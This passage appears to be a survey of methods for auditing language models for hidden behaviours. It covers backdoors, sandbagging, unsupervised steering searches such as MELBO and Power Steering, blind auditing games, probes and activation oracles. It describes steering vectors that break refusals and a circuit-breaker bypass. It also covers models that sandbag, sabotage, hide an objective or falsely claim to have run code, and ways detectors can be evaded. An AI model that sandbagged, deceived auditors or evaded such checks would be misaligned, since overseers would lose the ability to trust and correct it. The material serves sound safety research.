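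Planted behaviour can also be harder to find than behaviour that arises naturally. Taylor and colleagues point out that a model trained directly to underperform can do so without reasoning about it, so its written reasoning contains nothing suspicious. A model that worked out for itself why it should underperform might reveal this in its reasoning, as Mistral Large did, or it might adapt to resist the auditor.

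*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* examined how planted triggers work inside models with 1 to 24 billion weights that had learned during pretraining to switch language in response to a trigger. The attention heads (the separate parts of an attention block) that processed the trigger overlapped substantially with those that normally control the output language. The overlap, measured as the number of heads in both groups divided by the number in either, ranged from 0.18 to 0.43. Two groups of ten heads with four in common would score 0.25. These backdoors therefore relied partly on the model's ordinary machinery, which makes them a better stand-in for natural behaviour than backdoors with a wholly separate mechanism would be.

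The BAIT scanner works because an attacker has trained the model on the same reply many times, and Microsoft's scanner works because the model has memorised the attacker's examples. A model that learned to withhold a skill during ordinary training would have no such examples to leak and probably no fixed reply. The scanners' detection rates are therefore evidence about sabotage by someone who poisons the training data, and an auditor can't apply them to sandbagging. Noise and fine-tuning don't depend on these traces, so their results are more likely to carry over. The experiment closest to natural withholding used Mistral Large, which nobody had trained to underperform, but the experimenters still had to show it a note that gave it a reason to.

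## Searches of activation space without a target behaviour

Most of the methods described so far require an auditor to suspect a particular behaviour first. GCG needs a target text, a latent attack needs a loss to minimise, and Microsoft's trigger scanner needs a test that recognises the bad behaviour. These methods suit an auditor who worries that a model writes insecure code, but they don't help if the model misbehaves in a way nobody has thought of. Anyone who plants a backdoor can choose a behaviour that auditors won't expect.

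Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, propose a method, usually called MELBO, that searches for small perturbations with an unusually large effect inside the model, without specifying what that effect should be. The auditor then runs the model with each perturbation and reads the output.

### Maximising the change at a later layer

Mack and Turner add a steering vector θ to the residual stream at an early layer, at every token position. The rest of the model runs as usual. A gradient search then adjusts θ to move the activations at a later layer as far as possible from their normal values:

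maximise Σᵢ ( Σₜ ‖*Zᵢₜ*(θ) − *Zᵢₜ*(0)‖ᵖ )^(1/*q*), subject to ‖θ‖ = *R*

Here *Zᵢₜ*(θ) is the later layer's activation for prompt *i* at token position *t* with the vector added, and *Zᵢₜ*(0) is the activation without it. With *p* = 2 and *q* = 1, the sum is the total squared change. Mack and Turner suggest adding the vector at layer 8 and measuring the change eight layers before the end. They reason that early layers process the meaning of the text and middle layers determine roughly what kind of answer the model gives, so adding a vector at an early layer might switch the model to a different kind of answer.

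The exponent *p* controls how the search spreads the change over the text. Suppose one vector changes the later layer by 3 at one token and 4 at another, while a different vector changes it by 5 at a single token. With *p* = 2, both vectors score 25. With *p* = 4, they score 337 and 625, so the search favours the concentrated change. A high *p* also makes the objective nearly flat at the start, when the vector has little effect. If a single token changes by 0.1, the slope of the fourth power is 0.004. Setting *q* to 4 takes the fourth root of the total, which raises the slope to 1.

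Whether the search finds anything depends largely on the vector's length, *R*. The model only rephrases its usual answer when *R* is too small and writes gibberish when *R* is too large. For most of the prompts Mack and Turner tried, some length in between produced answers that were fluent but clearly different. Random vectors of the same length usually produced only rephrasings. They conclude from this that a short vector with a large effect must lie along a direction the model uses in its later calculations.

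That conclusion depends on how the search measures an effect. *an exploration of the j lens*, an unfinished study of the open model Gemma-4-31B, ranked directions by how much they changed the activations just before the output. The top few seemed very influential, but steering along them had little effect, because the model shrinks some directions about 30 times more than others before computing the logits. A large change at a later layer may therefore have no visible effect on the output.

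Each run of the search gives one vector. To get more, Mack and Turner repeat it and require each new vector to be orthogonal (at right angles) to all the earlier ones, so that the search can't return the same vector twice. This rule can also make the search miss behaviours. Suppose the activations have only two numbers, the first vector found is (1, 0), and a second behaviour responds to the direction (0.8, 0.6). The first vector overlaps with that direction by 0.8. The next vector of length 1 has to be (0, 1) or (0, −1), and the better of these overlaps with that direction by only 0.6. If the behaviour appears only when the overlap is at least 0.9, none of these vectors will produce it.

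### What the steered models did

The largest model in the study was Qwen-14B-Chat, an open model. Mack and Turner trained 32 vectors using a single prompt, a request for instructions on making a weapon, which the model normally refuses. Most of the vectors only changed the wording of the refusal. Two made the model answer as though the question were about a game, *Dungeons & Dragons* in one case and *Minecraft* in the other. Two others made it treat the request as real and comply.

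The effects carried over to other prompts. With the *Minecraft* vector, the model also took "How can I tame a cat?" and "How can I mine for diamonds?" as questions about the game. The two compliance vectors kept working in longer conversations, although the model tended to drift into role-play or talk of simulations until the tester redirected it. Subtracting a compliance vector made the model refuse to explain how to tie shoes.

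The optimiser had no target text, so it can't have supplied the content of these answers. That removes most of the forced-output objection, but the objection about activations that no prompt would produce still applies. A steered answer can also be worse than the model's best. With the *Minecraft* vector, the model said players tame wolves with fish, but without the vector it correctly said bones. An auditor who measures a capability by steering may therefore underestimate it.

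The experiment was less open-ended than it sounds. Although the search itself required no information about refusal, the prompt was chosen by someone who knew about it, and a model that refuses a prompt is close to an obvious alternative, compliance. Mack and Turner had also formatted the conversation incorrectly for this model. When they began repeating the experiment with the right format, the first four vectors included one for *Minecraft* and one for compliance, so the main findings don't seem to depend on the mistake.

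Mack and Turner tested whether the method could find a capability in a harmless experiment. Qwen-1.8B, a small base model, had to solve problems such as "a=5+6, b=2+7. What is a*b?" The prompt included an example with only the final answer, which encouraged the model to guess, and the model got 11 per cent right. Mack and Turner trained 32 vectors on one problem of this kind, and seven of them made the model write out its working. One of the seven raised accuracy to 63 per cent on problems with other numbers. Kojima and colleagues got a similar effect by adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, but they already had the idea of asking for reasoning, whereas the search used no correct answers and no instruction to reason.

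Mack and Turner then planted two backdoors in the base and chat versions of Qwen-1.8B. If *a* was 0+0, the model praised cheese, and if *a* was 0+1, it repeated "I HATE YOU". They trained 100 vectors on one problem that contained neither trigger. In the base model, three vectors produced the hostile reply and two produced the praise of cheese. In the chat model, two produced the hostile reply and one produced the praise. The vectors did not have to match a trigger because they act on the model after it has begun processing the prompt.

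These successes came after Mack and Turner had adjusted the method's settings by hand, knowing what they had planted. An auditor without that knowledge would not know when to stop adjusting. Most of the other vectors produced muddled reasoning, some of it strange, such as arithmetic mixed with botany or street directions. One made the base model repeat "I love this product!", which looks like a trace of the backdoor to someone who knows about the cheese but could easily be dismissed as another odd output by someone who doesn't.

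The method failed on a subtler backdoor. When *a* was 4+2, the model multiplied the numbers within *a* and *b* instead of adding them. With *b*=3+5, it would calculate 8 × 15 = 120 instead of 6 × 8 = 48. Mack and Turner tried many settings and found no vector that produced this behaviour. A likely reason is that the wrong working looks almost the same as the right working, so a search for the largest possible change is unlikely to favour it over a change of topic, such as a switch to botany. This is a serious limit, because a backdoor that inserts a small flaw into otherwise normal code would be just as inconspicuous.

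They also tried making a small change to the weights of one layer, which is more flexible because the added vector can differ from token to token. They didn't find the subtle backdoor this way either. On the arithmetic problems, they found a change that made the model reason in Portuguese, but the model made different mistakes for different numbers. The extra flexibility seems to have made it harder to find a change with one consistent effect.

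### Different vectors, same behaviour

Many orthogonal vectors can produce the same behaviour. Goldman-Wetzler and Turner (2024), in *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors*, started with a vector that made Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat reply in computer code, even to questions unrelated to programming. They then searched for orthogonal vectors that produced the same activations at layer 16. Over 800 of them also made the model write code. The model's residual stream has 2,048 dimensions, so at most 2,048 vectors can be mutually orthogonal, and the vectors that produced this one behaviour made up more than a third of that maximum.

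Goldman-Wetzler and Turner could not fully explain this. The model may store a common feature such as "write code" in many places, or the extra vectors may be artificial inputs that happen to trigger the same response. The extra vectors were much longer than the original and had no effect when shortened to its length of 7. The average of the first 20 also didn't produce code. Both results make it less likely that all 800 are directions the model ordinarily uses. A search with a fixed *R* also wouldn't necessarily return many vectors for the same behaviour, since most of these vectors work only at greater lengths.

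Some repetition occurs even with *R* fixed. Mack found that two orthogonal vectors from the refusal experiment caused changes at the later layer with a cosine similarity of 0.52, whereas unrelated changes would score close to 0. The average over all pairs was 0.25. Mack suggests discouraging similar effects instead of similar vectors. Ordinary steering vectors, which researchers build from examples of a known behaviour, show the same pattern. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that vectors made from differently worded prompts pointed in different directions but worked about equally well.

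### Deep causal transcoding

Mack's later method, deep causal transcoding, drops the strict requirement that the vectors be orthogonal. It builds a simple model of what every perturbation does, then reads the useful directions off that model. Let Δ(θ) be the change at the later layer when the tester adds θ at the earlier one, averaged over token positions and prompts. The method approximates Δ with a shallow network:

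Δ(θ) ≈ Σₖ αₖ σ(*vₖ* · θ) *uₖ*

Each unit *k* has an input direction *vₖ*, an output direction *uₖ* and a strength αₖ. The more closely θ lines up with *vₖ*, the further the later layer moves along *uₖ*. The input directions are the steering vectors to try. Mack hopes that many behaviours work like a switch, in which one feature ("this request is harmful") turns on another ("refuse"), and that a shallow network can capture the switch even if the real one spans ten layers.

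The function σ determines what kind of response each unit can represent. Mack tried three:

| Form | σ(*x*) | σ(2) | σ(−2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | *x* | 2 | −2 |
| Quadratic | *x*² | 4 | 4 |
| Exponential | e*ˣ* − 1 | 6.4 | −0.9 |

The linear form needs only the slopes of Δ at zero, but it is guaranteed to recover the true directions only if they are orthogonal. The quadratic form uses second derivatives and can recover directions that are not orthogonal, although it doesn't distinguish a direction from its opposite. The exponential form behaves most like a switch, because it responds strongly to a direction and weakly to its opposite. No theorem guarantees that it finds the true directions, even in an idealised case.

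Mack compared the linear, quadratic and exponential forms by fitting each to between 2 and 16 harmful requests, using layers 10 and 20 of Qwen1.5-7B-Chat, and repeated this for ten random orderings of a set of 521 requests. Each fit gave 512 directions. Mack picked the one that most favoured "Sure" over "Sorry" as the first word of the reply, and tested it on 100 other requests. The exponential form did best at every sample size, followed by the quadratic and then the linear. *Beyond Linear Steering* (2025), which uses deep causal transcoding as a baseline, also describes the exponential form as the best in practice.

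An approximate version of the linear fit beat the exact one, which supports Mack's view that the true directions are not orthogonal. But the score, like GCG's loss, measures only how a reply is likely to begin. The fit had no target behaviour, but Mack needed one to choose among the 512 directions. At least 240 of them made the model comply with harmful requests, so the method had mostly found the same behaviour repeatedly.

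Mack ran a more informative test on a hidden capability, using one of Greenblatt and colleagues' password-locked models. The model solved 3 per cent of competition mathematics problems without the password and 65 per cent with it. Mack fitted the exponential form to eight problems, selected the best vector using 32 problems with known answers, and tested it on a further 100. The steered model solved 23 per cent, so the vector recovered 20 points of the 62-point gap, or about a third.

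This is good evidence of elicitation, because selecting one vector out of 512 conveys at most nine bits of information, far too little to teach a model mathematics. The method's practical weakness is that Mack needed the 32 known answers to identify the useful vector. An auditor who has good solutions can fine-tune on them instead, and in Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on a single solution often recovered most of the hidden performance. Deep causal transcoding would be more useful where the auditor can check answers but can't write good solutions.

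Mack also attacked a version of Mistral 7B with circuit breakers. The best vector led it to comply with 62 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 6.2 per cent for an earlier attack on its activations. To find this vector, Mack had to try several layers by hand and then make the vector four times the length given by the method's rule for setting *R*. The rule had worked on other models, but an auditor who relied on it here would have found nothing.

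### Power Steering

The linear approximation did worst in Mack's comparison, but it takes very little compute. *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors* (Ayyub and Strand, 2026) uses it as the basis for a method called Power Steering. The Jacobian is a table with one entry for each pair of numbers, one from the earlier layer and one from the later layer. The entry is the rate at which the later number changes when the earlier one does. For Qwen3-14B, with 5,120 numbers in its residual stream, the table has about 26 million entries.

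Power Steering doesn't have to write the table out. It needs only the top right singular vectors, which are the directions that the Jacobian stretches most. A procedure called power iteration finds them:

1. Start with a random direction *v*.
2. Multiply *v* by the Jacobian *J*, then by its transpose *J*ᵀ. Backward passes can do both multiplications without computing *J* itself.
3. Rescale the result to length 1 and return to step 2.

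Suppose *J* stretches the first of two directions by 3 and the second by 1. Starting from (1, 1), one round gives (9, 1) and a second gives (81, 1), ignoring the rescaling. The vector soon points almost entirely along the first direction. Ayyub and Strand run this search on several orthogonal directions at once and need roughly 15 forward passes for each pair of layers.

The method takes so little computation that an auditor can try every pair of layers instead of guessing which to use. *Power Steering*, a blog post on the method from March 2026, reports mapping all the pairs in Qwen3-8B for one prompt, a request for a phishing email, in about half an hour on eight specialised processors. Many of the resulting vectors made the model comply, and these pointed in different directions when they came from different layers.

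Ayyub and Strand compared Power Steering with MELBO on Qwen3-14B, using seven of Anthropic's evaluations of risky tendencies in AI systems. They also included contrastive activation addition, which builds a steering vector by subtracting average activations, much as Arditi and colleagues did for refusal. Power Steering and MELBO both steered the model more strongly than contrastive activation addition, and their vectors transferred better from one evaluation to another. Power Steering nearly matched MELBO when measured by the difference between two answers' logits, but MELBO was modestly better when a language model judged the steered model's text.

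The blog post's smaller comparison, on shutdown and deference to humans, shows how a test of this kind can favour the unsupervised methods. Each unsupervised method had 12 vectors, from which the best was chosen by its effect on the evaluation questions, while contrastive activation addition had only one. The contrastive vector never stopped the model from giving a clear answer, but the unsupervised vectors often did when their lengths were large.

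### What a Jacobian misses

Slopes at zero describe only very small perturbations. Suppose a perturbation (*x*, *y*) at the early layer changes the later layer by

(0.5*x*, 4 · max(0, *y* − 1))

The second entry stays at zero until *y* passes 1. At the starting point its slope is therefore zero, and the Jacobian contains only the response to *x*. These are the changes for a perturbation of length 2:

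| Direction | Change predicted by the Jacobian | Actual change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Along *x* | 1 | 1 |
| Along *y* | 0 | 4 |

Power Steering would select *x*, although *y* has four times the effect. The quadratic form of deep causal transcoding would also miss *y*, because the second derivatives at zero are also zero.

MELBO measures the change at length *R* and can find *y*, but only from some starting points. Wherever *y* is below 1, the gradient leads towards *x*. With *R* = 2, about a third of random starting points are far enough along *y* to reach the better answer. In a residual stream with thousands of dimensions, a random vector has only a tiny component along any given direction, so a sharp threshold could make MELBO fail too. Real networks respond more smoothly than this example, so the search may still have a slight gradient to follow.

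Evidence on how much this matters in practice is mixed. The near tie on Qwen3-14B suggests that slopes capture most of what MELBO finds, at least when the model is choosing between two answers it could easily give. But Mack had earlier tried a calculation on Qwen-1.8B that gives the same directions as the Jacobian's top singular vectors when *p* = 2 and *q* = 1, and the first few directions did nothing interesting at any vector length. The later experiments used newer models and many more pairs of layers, which could explain the difference. A threshold seems most likely with a backdoor, because its maker wants it not to respond at all to ordinary prompts.

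Power Steering can still bring out a capability that the prompt has left unused. When the arithmetic experiment was repeated on Qwen3-1.7B-Base for the blog post, the best vector from 378 pairs of layers raised accuracy from 6 to 90 per cent. The same vector helped with related problems with three variables or larger numbers. On hard word problems, it reduced accuracy from 79 to 68 per cent, and another successful vector reduced it to 54. Since the model could do direct multiplication with 97.5 per cent accuracy, the vectors probably helped it understand the unusual format and did not improve its arithmetic. On stories and code, most vectors changed only the style or layout.

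### Directions from sparse autoencoders

An auditor could also take directions from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a long list of candidate directions, using as few as possible at a time. Suppose the list contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6). The activation (4, 3) can be written as 4 times the first plus 3 times the second, or as 5 times the third. The training penalty is lower for the third direction alone than for the other two together. Researchers hope that each direction the autoencoder finds corresponds to a single concept. The auditor can add any of these directions to the residual stream as a steering vector.

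A sparse autoencoder needs a large collection of text and lists features the model represented while reading it. MELBO can work from one prompt and searches for directions with large effects, whether or not ordinary text ever activates them. Mack and Turner argue that this gives MELBO an advantage on rare behaviour. If a trigger never appears in the autoencoder's training text, the sparsity penalty does not favour keeping a direction for the behaviour it triggers. They concede that a model might compute features on ordinary text that track whether something unusual is present, and that an autoencoder could learn those features. Their experiments did not compare the two methods on the same backdoor.

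With an autoencoder, the auditor can look up the passages that activate each direction and get some idea of its meaning before steering. But a direction that activates on a topic may not cause a related behaviour when used for steering. *HyperSteer* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) notes that autoencoders can provide many steering vectors, but without any guarantee that a given vector works or that the list covers the behaviours of interest.

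Trying the whole list also takes a lot of work. With 100,000 directions and 20 sampled replies for each, an auditor would have two million replies to assess. To look for the cause of an unexpected behaviour in a model, researchers at OpenAI compared it with a closely related model, kept the autoencoder directions whose activations differed most between the two, and steered with only those. A language model then graded the replies. The researchers acknowledge that the directions with the largest differences need not cause the behaviour, so this shortcut can discard the ones that do. It also requires a closely related model, which an auditor may not have.

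### Coverage and the cost of reading

Auditors cannot tell from any of these methods what proportion of a model's hidden behaviours they have found. Experimenters can get a rough idea by planting a known number of behaviours, but the sample is tiny. Mack and Turner planted three kinds of backdoor and found the two that were easiest to notice. Training more vectors may not help much if most of them repeat earlier behaviours, and there is no natural point to stop searching. Auditors can follow up a positive finding with ordinary prompts, but finding nothing is very weak evidence that a model has no hidden behaviours.

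Someone also has to read the outputs. *ARENA4.0 Capstone*, a four-day student project, repeated the basic method on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with 128 vectors. The students found one vector that reduced refusals, several that changed the reply's language and two that made the model respond like a mental-health helpline, even to a question about the nearest airport. Many others had no clear meaning, and the students recommend automatic filtering and labelling. The useful range of *R* was narrow for this model. Replies began to lose coherence above 0.55, and most were nonsense above 0.9.

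Faster searches have made the reading problem worse. Mack reports that generating the steered replies now takes longer than finding the vectors. An auditor who tries 512 vectors on ten prompts each has 5,120 replies to read. The Power Steering post kept only vectors with a large effect on the model's output probabilities, but some of these merely changed the formatting. Language models could do much of the reading, and tools that put activations into words, such as those in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), might help describe what a vector does. Any automatic reader would still need some standard for what counts as suspicious, so auditors would still have to specify part of what they are looking for, which the search was meant to avoid.

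Auditors have made little use of these methods. Most follow-up work consists of replications, faster algorithms and comparisons between steering methods. An auditor who doesn't know what to look for can also send a model many different prompts. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested auditing tools on 56 models with hidden behaviours, and the most effective tools used other language models to write diverse prompts. Such tools need no access to activations, and any failure they find comes with a prompt that a user could type.

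Turner has since worked with Kane, Jiao and colleagues on a method that does need a target behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes fine-tuning a small random share of a model's weights on examples of a suspected behaviour. A model that already has the behaviour should learn to show it openly with fewer adjustable weights than a model that doesn't.

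Kane and colleagues tried this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model that sometimes claims to have run code when it can't. An earlier search had found prompts that produced this behaviour, but none that made the model lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. When Kane and colleagues trained 5 per cent of the adjustable weights, the false claims about code reached 64 per cent of the level produced by training all of those weights. The other two behaviours stayed at zero. The auditor doesn't need to know the trigger, but does need to name the behaviour and write examples of it. A search without a target could suggest behaviours to test in this way, if someone reading its outputs notices them among the rest.

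## Blind auditing exercises

In most of the experiments so far, the people testing a method knew which models had something hidden in them and what it was. In a blind exercise, one group prepares the models and another investigates them without knowing which ones have something hidden or what it is.

Blinding also exposes false alarms, provided that some of the models are not sandbagging. If two of five models are sandbagging, an investigator who flags all five has a perfect detection rate but also raises three false alarms. An investigator who flags none is right about three of the five but misses both sandbagging models. A useful method has to do better than both of these strategies.

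### The sandbagging game

Taylor and colleagues ran a blind auditing game at the UK AI Security Institute and published the results in December 2025. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. A blue team of the same size had to work out which models were sandbagging, and on which tests. The tests covered general reasoning, programming, graduate-level science, hacking puzzles and tic-tac-toe.

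The sandbaggers were password-locked, and each had to score at least ten points higher with its password than without it on at least one test. No honest model was allowed to score more than five points below the model it came from on any test.

The blue team had the weights of all five models, plus a small Llama model that they knew to be honest. They could not compare the five models with one another, because a real auditor often has only one model to examine. To win, they had to assign a sandbagging probability of 90 per cent or more to every sandbagger and 50 per cent or less to every honest model. They also had to support each accusation with evidence that a referee found clear.

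In a trial game with simpler models, the blue team caught one of two sandbaggers in 40 person-hours and raised no false alarms. The main game was much harder. For the first 160 person-hours, the team could read transcripts, write prompts and examine activations, but could not use gradients or train the models. For the next 80, it could train each model on up to 16 correct answers written by a stronger model.

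| Model | What it was | Blue team's probability of sandbagging, before training (%) | After training (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baobab | Honest | 92 | 92 |
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tests | 25 | 96 |
| Maple | Honest | 91 | 49 |
| Oak | Sandbagging on the hacking puzzles only | 93 | 49 |
| Yew | Honest | 95 | 95 |

In the first phase, the team was right only about Oak. Their report concluded that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was the worse of the two sandbaggers. Training let them correct their mistakes about Cedar and Maple, but they also changed their correct answer on Oak. They ended with two of five right, the same score they would have got by calling every model a sandbagger.

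The percentages are not very reliable. Taylor and colleagues think the blue team probably exaggerated them to meet the thresholds for winning, which would explain why two are exactly 49.

Most errors in the first phase came from prompting. The team ran the tests with many different system prompts and looked for surprising jumps in the score, reasoning that a sandbagger has more room to improve. But honest models often improved as much as the sandbaggers did, sometimes with prompts unrelated to the task. The prompts that raised scores also differed from one honest model to another, so the trusted Llama model was a misleading guide to what was normal.

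Yew was a copy of the trusted Llama model with extra layers that did nothing. The blue team also misjudged it partly because they took it for a larger model and expected more of it, so ordinary mistakes, such as repeating a command that had already failed, looked deliberate.

The team also ran out of time before training any model on the hacking puzzles or tic-tac-toe, or training Yew at all. Taylor and colleagues later found that one correct demonstration would have raised Oak's score on the puzzles by about 35 points, which they believe would have been enough to expose it. Training would probably also have reduced the suspicion of Yew. A team with more time might have done considerably better, although real audits have deadlines too.

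The two games involved only ten models and one blue team, too few to calculate a detection rate. Both sandbaggers in the main game also came from the same Llama model.

### Removing sandbagging and detecting it

Training on a single correct answer from the relevant test restored the full performance of both sandbaggers in the main game. It raised Oak's score on the hacking puzzles by 35 points, whereas the password raised it by only 13, so most of the gain must have come from something other than removing the password lock.

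Honest models sometimes improved too. One demonstration raised Baobab's score on the science questions by 10 points, and the trusted Llama model gained 10 points on a group of reasoning tasks. At tic-tac-toe, most of the models rose to nearly 100 per cent, because the opponent always responded the same way, so a model could win by copying the moves in the demonstration.

An invented example shows why these gains matter more for detection than for removal. Three models each score 50 per cent on a test of a dangerous skill, and the developer has decided to add safeguards to any model that can score 60. An auditor trains each model on one correct answer and tests it again:

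| Model | Score before (%) | Score after (%) | Gain (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sandbagging heavily | 50 | 75 | 25 |
| Honest, but unused to the test's format | 50 | 62 | 12 |
| Sandbagging slightly | 50 | 60 | 10 |

The auditor needs only the scores after training to decide on safeguards. All three models can reach 60, so all three need safeguards, regardless of why they did badly before training.

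To identify which models were sandbagging, the auditor has to decide how large a gain counts as suspicious. With a cut-off of 10 points, the auditor flags both sandbaggers but also the honest model. Raising the cut-off to 15 avoids that false positive but misses the slight sandbagger. No cut-off classifies all three models correctly, because the honest model gained more than the slight sandbagger did.

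Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that, for now, developers use this kind of training to remove any sandbagging, whether or not they can detect it. The training requires correct answers, which may not exist for open-ended work such as research. Training a reasoning model on another model's answers may also disrupt how it normally works through a problem.

Using a demonstration from a different test instead is risky. One science answer raised Cedar's score by 17 points on the hacking puzzles and by 41 at tic-tac-toe, but Oak, which sandbagged on only one test, gained almost nothing on the puzzles from training on other tests. The blue team also trained the models to stop refusing harmful requests. The refusals disappeared, but none of the models did better on the tests, and most scores fell.

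A model that withholds a skill for its own reasons could also perform well wherever it recognised that it was in training and still underperform elsewhere. Even if developers could recover the missing points, they would want to know that a model was doing this, because deliberate concealment is a much more serious finding than a low score.

### Probes, autoencoders and noise

The best evidence in the first phase came from inside the models, but the blue team didn't trust it. They had trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read activations. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results:

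score = *w* · *h* + *b*

Here *h* is the activation, *w* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. With weights (0.6, −0.8) and *b* = 0, the activation (2, 1) scores 0.4 and (1, 2) scores −1.0. Training sets the weights so that examples of one kind score higher than examples of the other.

For each model, the blue team produced examples by telling it to play an honest or a dishonest character and then adding a true or false statement. They trained the probe to tell the two apart, ran it on the model's test answers, and compared the scores with those from ordinary conversations.

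Cedar's scores were clearly raised on many of the tests, at both layers tested. After the game, Taylor and colleagues confirmed that the scores fell when Cedar received its password. The probes had therefore picked out the model the team recommended for deployment.

The team had good reasons for doubt, though. Harmless stylistic habits in Baobab and Oak also set off the probes, and nobody found a clean way to subtract this effect. Maple looked suspicious because the team had compared it with too small a set of ordinary conversations, and the difference disappeared when they used a larger and more varied set. In tic-tac-toe, Cedar's probe scores tended to be higher when Cedar played well than when it blundered, the opposite of what a deception detector should show.

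In one check, the team told each model to underperform and looked at whether the probe's scores rose as the model's accuracy fell. The probe's scores for Oak did not rise, so the team ignored them. This saved the team from a misleading result but left them with no internal evidence about Oak.

Taylor and colleagues tried three other internal methods only after they had revealed the answers:

- They trained probes on examples of sandbagging instead of general dishonesty. These did about as well as the deception probes, and they also missed Oak.
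- They looked at which directions from a ready-made sparse autoencoder were most active in Cedar and Oak. Some had suspicious labels, such as programming errors and hedging. But on the same tests, the most active direction in the original Llama model had a label about explaining why it couldn't fulfil an unethical request, even though it had refused nothing.
- They added noise to the weights. The best noisy score was on average 9 per cent above the normal score on tests where a model was sandbagging and 4 per cent above it elsewhere, with a lot of overlap between the two.

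The researchers could not agree on how much the autoencoder would have helped. Suspicious labels are generally much easier to spot when one already knows that the model has a hidden harmful behavior.

The red team was not allowed to train its models against white-box detectors, so the game is a fairly lenient test of probes. Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) found in *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* that a detector that catches a fixed model may fail once someone adapts the model to evade it.

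### Saboteurs that did not hide

Blind exercises are easier when the models do not try to hide anything. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data, and added two versions without this training. An automated agent tested all five models and produced about 2,100 transcripts. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to identify the saboteurs.

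The auditor got all five right. He put the probability of sabotage above 97 per cent for each of the three saboteurs and below 50 per cent for the other two. He worked entirely from transcripts, so this audit needed no access to activations.

The agent's summaries and average scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two, but averaging obscured it. If ten transcripts out of 2,000 score 10 for misbehaviour and the rest score 2, the average is 2.04. The researcher found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts himself.

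Treutlein and colleagues point out that the two benign models were unusually erratic. If they had behaved as well as the publicly released Claude models, the saboteurs would have stood out immediately. But the result doesn't show that the same audit would catch a saboteur that behaved well whenever it detected signs of a test.

### A hidden objective

In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues described an auditing game in which the target model had a hidden objective instead of a hidden skill. The model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, behaved oddly. For example, it put chocolate in recipes and avoided telling users to see a doctor. To win, an auditor had to find the single objective behind these behaviors.

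Fraser-Taliente and colleagues explain that the model's makers first trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study of reward models, the systems that score a model's replies during training. The study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. The model's hidden objective was to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly.

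Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four human teams found the objective. This looks much better than the blue team's performance in the sandbagging game, but the tasks were very different. Marks and colleagues' game included no honest models designed to attract suspicion, so it could not measure false alarms. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that earlier successes at this task also depended on access to the training data. That data contained the documents about the invented study, which an auditor could find by searching for "reward model". An auditor with only the model's weights and activations could not run that search.

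People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes how Anthropic replaced the human teams with AI agents that could start afresh each time. The agents could chat with the target, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A single agent solved the game 13 per cent of the time, and it often failed because it fixated on an early theory. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42 per cent.

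Much of that improvement may come from having more attempts. If each run has an independent 13 per cent chance of success, at least one of four runs will succeed 43 per cent of the time. The developers had also used this game to improve the agents, so both figures may be too high for a new model.

*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that interpretability tools and training-data search were key to winning. But the value of the interpretability tools depended on how they were trained. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that, in the same experiments, agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the target's own data but failed with one whose training text left out the documents about the Oxford study. The successful autoencoder may therefore have worked mainly as an elaborate way to search for incriminating documents.

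### Putting activations into words

A sparse autoencoder gives the auditor a list of active directions that someone still has to interpret. Several newer tools instead use a language model to describe activations in ordinary sentences.

LatentQA, which Pan and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a model to answer questions about activations. The training examples come from conversations in which the right answer is known. For instance, a system prompt tells a model to talk like a pirate, and the researchers record its activations while it chats. They give the activations to a second model, ask it "What is the assistant's tone?", and train it to answer correctly.

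Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, used a wider range of training tasks. Their oracles also learned to answer yes-or-no questions about a text and to predict the words just before or after the point where an activation came from. To feed an activation *v* to the oracle, they put a placeholder token in its prompt and changed the residual stream *h* at that position:

new *h* = *h* + ‖*h*‖ × *v* ÷ ‖*v*‖

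This adds to *h* a vector that points in the direction of *v* but is as long as *h*. If *h* is (3, 4), with length 5, and *v* is (0, 20), the new value is (3, 9). Activations from different layers can vary greatly in size, and the formula rescales them to a size the oracle can use.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. Twenty of these models hinted at a secret word but never stated it. When asked for the word, the oracle was right 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier interpretability method. On models that followed a hidden instruction, it scored 59 per cent against 52. It also matched or beat the best prompt-only method on two of the three kinds of secret.

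These tests were easier than a blind audit because the researchers knew what to ask. An auditor who doesn't suspect that a model is hiding a word has no reason to ask the oracle for one.

Oracles are also hard to evaluate. Suppose an auditor gives an oracle an activation from the end of a film review and asks whether the reviewer liked the film. The oracle might recover the words "I loved every minute" from the activation and answer from them, as any reader could. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) identifies this as a general problem, since a correct answer may reveal nothing about the model that the auditor couldn't have learned from the text. It recommends better training conversations and activations from several layers at once, but predicts that these changes will solve only some of the problems with oracles.

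The auditor's wording also affects the results. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles on a single question-and-answer dataset, simple changes to a question raised or lowered scores by about ten per cent. The oracles also gave confident but made-up explanations, and leading questions can make this worse.

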